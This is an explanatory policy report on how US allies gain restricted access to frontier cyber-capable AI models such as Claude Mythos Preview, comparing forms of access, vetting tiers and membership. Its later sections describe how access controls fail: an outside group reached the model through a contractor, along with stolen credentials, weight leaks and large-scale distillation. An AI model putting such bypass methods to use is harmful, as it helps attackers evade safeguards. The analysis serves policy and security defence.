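# Allied access to restricted frontier AI for defence and cyber protection

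## What allies are asking for, and why access is restricted

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies make almost all the frontier models that a US ally would trust with sensitive work. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Merchant (2026) counts 73 cutting-edge models from the United States and China in 2024 and 13 from the rest of the world. Merchant also cites an estimate that competing at the frontier costs around US$500 billion. Allies therefore import frontier models, and until recently they could assume the supply would continue.

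In April 2026 Anthropic, a US developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It offered the model only to organisations it chose, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon limited its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to vetted users as well. Under this kind of restricted access, a model is available only to users approved by the developer, a government or both. Most allied governments, banks and infrastructure operators were left without access. In June the leaders of seven large democracies discussed access for "trusted partners", according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. A month later, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Europe as tired of waiting for Washington to decide.

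### Weights and servers

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines weights as the numerical parameters that govern a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model without the developer, retrain it, or remove many of the safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks.

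Most users never have a copy of the model's weights. With hosted access, they send requests over a network to servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and receive only the answers. The developer can refuse a request, raise the price or close the account. Some developers publish their weights, which gives up that control, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best of these open-weight models several months behind the leading closed models.

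### What allies want the models for

Allies want the models for defence, intelligence, infrastructure protection, and research. One defence task is identifying and ranking targets. The *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access*, a campaigning document from June 2026, cites press reports that US forces used Anthropic's Claude for this in the strikes on Iran that began in February. The letter's evidence is second-hand, but it shows what its signatories think they stand to lose.

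For intelligence, USSC's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* gives the example of finding malware. An agency that finds a suspicious program on a government network usually has no source code for it and must work out what it does. Anthropic's own technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes how Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from a finished program.

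Protecting infrastructure mostly means finding and fixing flaws in the software that a bank, grid or network runs on before attackers can exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries a large amount of internet traffic, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious. Research institutes want the models partly to study them. A typical task is to try prompts that might get past a model's safeguards and record which ones work.

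Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a slightly older model may not be good enough for security. Attackers will have AI nearly as capable as the best, through stolen models, open-weight releases and tricks that defeat safeguards, so a state that defends itself with something weaker will be at a disadvantage. Merchant therefore wants Australia to seek parity with whatever the United States can use at home.

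### Five forms of access

In the most limited form of access, an ally receives only the findings from a model that somebody else runs. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that Anthropic reportedly agreed in May to brief the Financial Stability Board, the international body that watches for risks to the financial system. A recipient can warn its banks and patch the flaws it hears about. But it cannot use the model to check its own software, and it relies on the model's holder to decide what to look for, what to disclose and when. In April, Anthropic was withholding the details of more than 99% of the flaws it had found because nobody had yet fixed them.

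Testing before release is a deeper form of access, in which a public body examines a model before the public can use it. The clearest example is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave the model a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI added that the network had no active defenders and that setting off alarms carried no penalty. Governments can use such results to anticipate what models will be able to do, but permission to test a model falls far short of permission to protect hospitals with it.

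How much a tester learns also depends on the type of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the tester sees only the model's answers, from white-box access, where the tester can inspect the weights and training data. Both require the developer's consent, and perhaps the US government's. In September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to review new American models before AISI tested them. By October, the White House had reversed its position, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

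Hosted access lets an ally do its own work. Glasswing members reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and can scan their own code as often as they can pay for it. But the ally depends on the provider for as long as it uses the model. Leicht rejects ordinary hosted access as a way to supply a strategic resource, because its terms are seldom enforceable and the sellers are young companies still experimenting with prices and products. Governments can also cut off access. A US order in June 2026 did this to foreign users of two Anthropic models, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* took it as proof that allies can lose a frontier model overnight.

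An ally may instead have a copy run on servers in its own territory, usually by an American cloud company. Sensitive data then stay in the country, and the ally can insist on security-cleared staff. Merchant thinks governments attach too much importance to this. Amazon Web Services is to operate Australia's A$2 billion top-secret cloud, due in 2027. Although the building is in Australia, the US company will own the chips and make the operating decisions, and Australia has no alternative provider at that level of classification.

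Possession of the weights is the deepest form of access. The ally downloads an open-weight model, or a developer physically transfers a closed one into a classified network, and from then on nobody can switch it off from abroad. The ally can inspect the model, adapt it and run it in secret. It can still fall behind, though, because having one version does not give it the next. Merchant calls transferred weights "a depreciating asset" because every update needs fresh permission. In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm complains that European Commission staff get outdated models from Llama, Meta's open-weight family, on the Commission's own servers.

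### Why one ability serves both sides

A vulnerability is a software flaw that somebody could abuse, an exploit is a working method of abusing it, and a patch is the repair. Attackers and defenders both look for vulnerabilities, and both can use exploits. Carlini and colleagues give an example from FreeBSD, an operating system that many servers use. From reading the code, they might have assumed that a standard protection made one 17-year-old flaw harmless. Only a working exploit, which Mythos Preview wrote without human help, showed that the protection did not apply there. The defenders learned from the exploit that the repair was urgent, but an attacker anywhere on the internet could have used the same exploit to take complete control of the server.

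Patches also help both defenders and attackers. Publishing one shows attackers where the flaw was, and Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most attacks already exploit known flaws that companies have not yet patched. In the tests Axios describes, Mythos built eight exploits from known flaws in an operating system's core, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours. Companies often need far longer to test a patch and schedule the downtime to install it.

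In April, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said that employees with no security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. Anthropic compared the model with its previous best model on flaws the earlier model had found in the Firefox browser. The earlier model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this. The skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, which Carlini and colleagues say also improved its patching.

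Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by an independent research group, assesses exploiting vulnerabilities separately from finding them. For exploiting, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and placed Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months, and even the low end is a real jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

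The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, and more searching with older models might have found many of the same bugs. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that its advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms overall and better judging which flaws mattered. Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models is "just not true".

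Merchant writes that no lesser model would be enough to patch the vulnerabilities if Mythos-level ability spread. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that an excluded ally could do much of the searching with models already on sale, and would mainly lack help in sorting real dangers from noise. Even an ally with full access would need enough engineers to fix the flaws it found. By late May, maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. In September, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings.

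### The case for restriction, and its risks

Anthropic held the model back mainly because it could develop exploits. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they worried most about the model's ability to combine separate flaws into a complete chain of attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that defenders need a head start before such abilities spread to people less careful with them. The company expects defenders to benefit more in the long run, but concedes that attackers could gain first if developers release models carelessly. In May it added that no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

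The logic of a head start is reasonable, but allies object because it mainly protects those who get it. Others benefit somewhat, since a flaw fixed in a common browser is fixed for users in every country. But none of the first Glasswing partners was going to search the software specific to a Belgian power grid or an Australian ministry.

But access also creates a risk of leakage, in which a model, its abilities, its findings or its users' data reach people not meant to have them. Someone may steal the model's weights or a password. A rival may use distillation, training its own model on the restricted model's answers to gain some of its abilities. Lists of unpatched flaws are dangerous in themselves, and a bank that submits its code to a hosted model sends information about its own weak points to someone else's servers. Hurel and colleagues find that each step towards deeper access allows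 better testing but increases security risk.

Jurisdictional risk falls mostly on the ally rather than the supplier. It is the risk that another state's law cuts off access, compels disclosure of data or conflicts with the user's own legal duties. Moving the servers abroad does not remove this risk. Merchant warns that American-run data centres abroad give Washington "jurisdictional hooks", and that where two countries' laws overlap, Australia is not guaranteed to prevail.

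Anyone granting access therefore needs a trust framework: rules for judging a user fit for access, supervising that user and, if necessary, removing it. RUSI, a London defence think tank, objects that no common one exists, and asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those left out. Six points allow a comparison between one case of allied access and another:

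1. Who decided: the developer, the US government, the ally, or several of them together.
2. By what test, and whether applicants could know it in advance.
3. What was shared, from a list of findings up to the weights.
4. What could leak, and to whom.
5. Whose law applied to the model, the servers and the data.
6. How access could end, and whether the user had any notice or appeal.

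## Project Glasswing: a company chooses the trusted users

Anthropic had already picked the members of Project Glasswing when it announced the project on 7 April 2026, and many had been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks. It named eleven outside partners: four large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), the hardware suppliers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. All eleven are American. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. Its stated criterion for these was that they "build or maintain critical software infrastructure", which also describes thousands of organisations it did not invite. Only maintainers of open-source software could apply for access.

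The terms were generous to members, who could scan their own code and open-source code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage practice attacks on their own systems. Once the free credits ran out, Anthropic would charge $25 for each million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model read and $125 for each million it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Members had few reporting duties. They were to share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able", while Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. According to Techzine, the company later told members they could also share findings with regulators, outside security teams, software maintainers and the press. This gave countries without a member a way to hear about flaws.

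### From fifty organisations to two hundred

Until June, only the US and UK governments had the model, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. The US National Security Agency was among the users. JPMorganChase was the only bank that Anthropic had named, but Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain of Reuters reported that Bank of America had been a member from the start. In April, the heads of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs told analysts that their banks also had access, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

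European banks had nothing comparable. Joachim Nagel, head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have the model to keep competition fair. The Decoder reported that of eight European national cybersecurity agencies Politico asked, only Germany's said it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Singapore's government told its parliament on 5 May that it had no direct access and that nobody should assume early access to every frontier model. ORF Middle East, a think tank that collected these reactions, found that Anthropic had not yet publicly announced any non-American company as a member.

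Within a month of the launch, Anthropic's choice of users depended on whom the White House would accept. At the end of April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, for a total of 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials had security concerns. They also thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its rivals, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying "Compute is not a constraint" and adding that talks with the government about new members were continuing.

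On 2 June Anthropic announced a larger expansion than the one the White House had opposed. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with partners and the US government. Many were in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Anthropic now chose members by a more specific criterion, that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements before joining, which was sensible because unauthorised users had reached the model in April.

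A test built around 100 million people favours large countries and multinational suppliers. Australia has about 27 million inhabitants, so an attack on a domestic Australian operator could not directly affect 100 million people. Anthropic applied the figure to "most" members, which left room for exceptions, but it did not say how it chose them.

Nor did it publish the new names. The membership below comes from members, ministers and reporters.

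| Member | Access from | Who confirmed or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| US and UK governments | Before June | Information Age |
| Eleven named partners and 40 or more others | April | Anthropic |
| Government of Japan and some Japanese financial institutions | 2 June | Japan's finance minister |
| Australian government and some Australian companies | 2 June | Australian Signals Directorate |
| NATO, South Korea's internet security agency, Samsung, SK Telecom, Okta | June expansion | The members, according to CPO Magazine |
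| SK Hynix, Euroclear, Swift, Intercontinental Exchange | June expansion | Financial Times |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | June expansion | Financial Times, according to Capital Brief |

Citing one person familiar with the matter, the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* lists Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. Capital Brief's summary of the report adds ENISA. CPO Magazine lists the members that had confirmed their own places. One of them, SK Telecom, later lost its place over alleged ties to China.

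### Japan asks the US Treasury

Officials of Japan's three largest banks (MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho) met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo on 12 May, and the American side signalled that it would consider their access to Mythos favourably, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The next day, Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey (2026), in *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*, quoted a source with direct knowledge who expected the banks to have the model by the end of May.

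Press accounts linked this to Bessent's meeting with the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Semafor wrote that the banks reportedly received access after the meeting. Nikkei said only that the two had probably discussed the subject, according to FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model*.

The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, gave a better account on the record to reporters late on 2 June, transcribed in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). Katayama said Bessent had made the commitment at a meeting of the two finance ministries, with a timetable of about two weeks, though it took three. Katayama had also raised the matter when Bessent called on the prime minister. The members were the Japanese government and "some" financial institutions, which Katayama would not name because the contracts were private.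 Japan's government had paid nothing.

Katayama called Anthropic a private company "at least in principle", but added that the government had taken the lead. Japan had taken its request to the US Treasury and thanked the Treasury when the request succeeded.

It is harder to say what the diplomacy achieved. Japan joined on the same day as more than a dozen other countries, most of which had no publicly reported promise from Bessent. Reuters had also reported in April that Anthropic wanted to bring in European and British banks, so an expansion to foreign banks was coming anyway. The public record doesn't show whether Japan secured a place it would otherwise have missed. Japan clearly did get advance notice, and its government set up a public-private working group that was due to meet on 14 May, nearly three weeks before access came. Katayama had also given the Americans a list of other sectors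 that Japan considered essential. As late as 19 May, Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) still described Europe's banks as relying on Anthropic's briefings to an international regulator.

Having access did not mean that work had started. Katayama said only companies such as Microsoft or Apple could do all the testing themselves, and outside specialists would do the practical work for everyone else. Japanese banks did not write all their own code, so their software vendors had to take part. A bank's access therefore extends to people at other firms, each of whom could leak a password or a list of flaws.

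### Australia waits two months

Australia looked well placed to get access. It belongs to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership with the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, and it had signed an agreement with Anthropic on 1 April, six days before the launch. But that agreement, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), was a statement of intent without legal effect and committed neither side to future arrangements.

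In Australia, Anthropic first briefed the central bank, the Treasury and 170 representatives of the country's most important infrastructure, according to Insurance Business' *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release*. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, warned organisations in April to improve their defences. The agency did not answer directly when Information Age asked whether it had sought access to the model. Japan's finance minister, by contrast, was publicly discussing Japan's request for access.

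The Directorate confirmed in June that the expansion covered the Australian government and some private companies. In iTnews' *Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia*, Anthropic said access was "tightly scoped" to organisations that defend critical infrastructure or build and run core systems. Capital Brief's reporters contacted nearly 40 companies and agencies for *Confusion reigns as corporate Australia waits for Mythos*, and none would confirm having the model. None of the four big banks had it, and neither did Transgrid, which runs electricity transmission lines.

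Anthropic estimated in June that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. That implies a head start of 8 to 14 months from April, and Australia spent two of those months waiting. The delay mattered little for shared software, which American members were already repairing, but mattered more for software that only Australians use.

The United States Studies Centre cited the delay in arguing that trusted allies should have priority, and warned of a long queue for future models. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* expects governments to negotiate access with each other, as they do for weapons. The United States sells Australia the F-35 fighter but never sold it the F-22. The comparison is apt in one respect, because being a close ally did not by itself decide access to either the fighters or the model.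 Australia joined on the same day as Japan and India, neither of which is in the Five Eyes, while Britain had the model from the start of spring. Nothing published shows an order of priority among allies.

### From invitations to an application form

Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to those on a list, whereas OpenAI put stricter automatic safeguards on GPT-5.5 and expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that vets defenders who want more of the model's cyber abilities. In June Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described this as a two-tier system. Vetting for the restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber model covers both the user and the intended use, which together determine the level of access. OpenAI also courted allies. Katayama said Japan had GPT-5.5 before it had Mythos, and the company promised EU bodies access to its cyber model. But OpenAI was no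 more independent of the US government than Anthropic was. By early summer the White House was controlling access to OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, starting with a small number of approved US organisations.

Anthropic moved towards the same design. Alongside Glasswing it already ran a smaller Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. After June it announced a wider version in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, along with $35 million in credits for people securing open-source software. On 6 October it merged the two programmes. The merged programme, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), opened the Mythos models to applicants at three levels. Anthropic's generally available models would continue to block most cyber work.

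The rules in force at the beginning of December, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), differ by tier:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking suspected flaws | Authorised practice attacks, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
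| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| Reviewer | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

Applicants first prove their identity. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants must then meet security requirements, which even at the lowest tier include a second login factor and replacing access keys at least every seven days. The upper tiers add background checks and company-controlled devices. A company's in-house team that runs practice attacks must also prove that it has a security programme and show evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Government teams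 have a separate, shorter list of requirements.

Approval covers an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission, and the clients usually see only finished work that the firm's staff have checked. No tier allows mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference or physical damage. Anthropic, an American company, keeps the data of any user without an exemption, including ministries, to look for misuse. It plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

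Anthropic tested the tiers by running its Opus 5.5 model on 50 simulated cyber tasks. Without approval, the safeguards stopped every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they still blocked 46 of the 50. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). A hospital with Defense Access can ask whether a flaw is real, but it will probably need a firm with Red Team Access to find out how far an attacker could get.

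For allies this was an improvement on April, because the published rules contain no nationality test and an Australian ministry or a Belgian grid operator can see in advance what evidence it needs. But existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Anthropic vets every member of this tier together with the US government. An ally that wants to join has to show why Red Team Access is not enough and describe the work it cannot do there. For a grid operator, this in effect means telling the US government how it plans to test attacks on its own grid.

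Removal is much less regulated than entry. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the rules don't provide for notice before a member is removed or a hearing afterwards.

### What the members found

The October announcement also reported that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source code found 5,500 more by October. Reviewers had rated more than 33,000 of the combined total as critical or high in severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That multiple may be too high, because the partners who replied may have been the ones with the most to report.

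Outsiders can check only a small part of this. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 300 flaws in public records that credited Anthropic or Glasswing. Much of the gap is probably legitimate, because a company that repairs its own private code has no reason to publish the flaw. Attackers had exploited 2 of the 300, one in the publishing system Ghost and the other in a file server called Rejetto. The Hacker News took this as a sign that not every flaw AI finds is dangerous. The low number could also mean that the programme worked and defenders fixed the flaws before anyone else found them.

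The number of fixes matters more than the number of findings, and a less restricted tool did well by that measure. Claude Security, a product built on the publicly available Opus 4.8 model, helped users patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. An ally without access to Mythos could have done that work in the spring.

Anthropic (2026) wrote on 8 October that, even with Glasswing, "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It started a programme that sends engineers as well as models to the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. A small utility with a two-person security team probably needs the engineers more than the models.

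### Should a company choose?

The practical argument for letting Anthropic choose the members is that it was ready to do so. Members were scanning code at large scale within weeks, while the US government had no procedure for allocating such a model. The White House shelved an executive order on testing frontier models in late May and issued a weaker, voluntary one on 2 June, the day Glasswing expanded. Anthropic also knew better than any ministry what the model could break. It had seen Mythos Preview find a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program built into many other programs, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic therefore had reason to invite the maintainers of obscure shared code as well as famous companies.

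This knowledge is less useful for deciding which countries' hospitals should come first, which is a political judgement in which Anthropic has commercial interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also sell access to the model. Amazon, Google and Broadcom had agreed to supply Anthropic with computing capacity. Members become paying customers when their credits end. The day before Anthropic announced the June expansion, it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Organisations spent two months lobbying the company for places.

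None of this proves that Anthropic chose badly. Any sensible list of the world's critical software would begin with much the same names, and the company was giving away up to $100 million of usage. The choice of banks is harder to defend, because JPMorganChase competes with European banks that had no access, which was Nagel's complaint. Switzerland's financial regulator had the opposite worry, that uncontrolled access for everybody would be a systemic risk. Admitting banks in every major financial centre under the same security rules could meet both concerns, but the June expansion did this only in part.

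Home-country bias is the objection allies feel most. The first list was plainly American. America makes most of the software, but that does not explain why Goldman Sachs had the model in April and no German bank did. Anthropic wanted to add more members in April, but the White House stopped it. When the White House took control of access to GPT-5.6, it began with American organisations only. Some allies would rather have a government than a company make these decisions, but that government would probably be the American one.

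In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might be the ideal home for this kind of work in the medium term. Such a body could publish the reasons for its decisions and hear appeals from members that lose access. By December the most powerful tier had a second reviewer, but this was the US government rather than an independent body.

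## The April 2026 breach of Mythos access, and how shared models leak

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a handful of people it had not invited began using Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public two weeks later. The users belonged to a private Discord group that seeks information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg's anonymous source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The source said the group had used the model regularly since the first day, though not for cybersecurity.

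The group reportedly needed little technical skill to gain access. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to Anthropic's systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that the group then guessed where the model was, using details of Anthropic's habits that had leaked from another company. According to Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), the group had also used other unreleased Anthropic models.

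Anthropic confirmed much less than this. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, the company told Agence France-Presse that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. VKTR noted that the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it still had access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published the investigation's outcome. Its later rules on background checks and company-controlled devices would make such a breach harder, whether or not this one prompted them.

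David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies, so a leak "was bound to happen", and that China must already have the model. Daring Fireball asked why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies had not also gained access. Neither offered evidence, but their worry is reasonable because an intelligence agency can recruit a contractor more easily than it can break into a well-defended data centre.

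Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) is weak evidence against it. The report describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one case, which involved distillation, concerned Mythos-class models. But the report covers only a selection of the cases Anthropic detected, and a competent spy would try hard to avoid detection.

Most likely, the model was dangerous and happened to reach people who wanted to play with it. Daring Fireball left out this possibility when it argued that either the model was dangerous and the breach was a colossal failure, or the breach did not matter and Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

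### Borrowed and stolen accounts

Whoever controls an approved user's account can use the model until somebody notices. Closing the account ends the access, so this is the easiest kind of leak to stop, but closing it does not recover anything the intruder has already made. The Discord group had access for two weeks before the press reported the breach, and Mythos Preview can turn a known flaw into a working exploit in a few hours.

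A supplier's account can be as useful to a thief as the customer's own. Hurel and colleagues give an example from August 2025, when thieves stole login tokens from Salesloft and used them to extract large volumes of data from customer databases that many companies had connected to its Drift chatbot. An ally that gives its software contractors access to a restricted model takes the same risk.

Hardware security keys and a second login factor stop most people who have only stolen a password, but not a contractor who logs in properly and lets friends use the session. To guard against that, the provider has to limit each account to what its holder's job requires, make credentials expire automatically and watch for unusual use. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials, and that these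 are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies the weights keeps the model permanently, because the developer cannot end access by closing an account. The copy loses value as better models appear, but the software it can attack may stay in service long after they do.

In the best-known case, Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The researchers had needed the files for their work, and a single leaked copy was enough to make the model public. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure because Meta had not meant to publish the model.

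Glasswing members never receive the weights, and nothing published about the April breach suggests that the Discord group did. An incident in October tested Anthropic's internal defences more directly. Outside researchers at Cathedral used AI agents to enter the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. They reached meeting notes, pay details and internal messages. Anthropic said they did not reach customer conversations, source code or weights, and that it shut off the access on the day Cathedral reported it, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). The separation between office systems and the model apparently held, but an intruder in the office systems could still learn who has access to the weights.

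Hurel and colleagues cite *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. It documents dozens of ways to attack weights and sets out five security levels, graded by the attacker that a system should be able to stop. These range from a level meant to stop amateurs to one meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Because weights are only as safe as the least secure place that holds them, an ally that wants its own copy of a frontier model should expect the developer, and probably Washington, to ask which level its data centre meets.

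Useful protections include secure enclaves and networks that block exports of large files. A secure enclave is hardware designed to run the model without letting its operator read the weights. Both protections limit what an ally can do with its copy. An ally that wants to inspect and adapt the model has to let some people read the weights.

### Distillation

A rival can distil a model by training its own on the model's answers, without access to the weights. The most valuable material is the model's step-by-step reasoning, which Anthropic normally shows users only in summary. The rival can copy the model's abilities without its safeguards, and nobody can undo the training afterwards.

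In 2026, Anthropic published three sets of figures on the distillation of its models. The February figures come from *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges with Claude and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the June figures for the Chinese company Alibaba, and ThePrint gives the much larger September figures.

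| Disclosed | Accused | Period of activity | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Before 23 February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. It is also unclear why the larger total involved far fewer accounts. The September report counted almost 200 million exchanges across five campaigns, according to *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026). All these figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee in February, Just Security reported, but OpenAI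 also competes with DeepSeek.

Even if the figures are accurate, they are weak evidence against giving allies access. The distillers used fraudulent accounts, and with one exception the cases in the September report involved models below the Mythos class. A vetted ministry that suddenly sent a million requests would be easy to spot. Misuse by a company that serves many clients would be harder to detect. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' live conversations through Claude, some containing sensitive information, and trained on the replies. Such traffic looks like ordinary business, so the provider needs to know whose work an approved company is doing.

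In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. If exchanges fell in proportion, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still yield about 15 million exchanges after a 90% cut, almost as many as Anthropic had counted from all three companies in February. After a 99% cut, it would yield 1.5 million.

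### Lists of unpatched flaws

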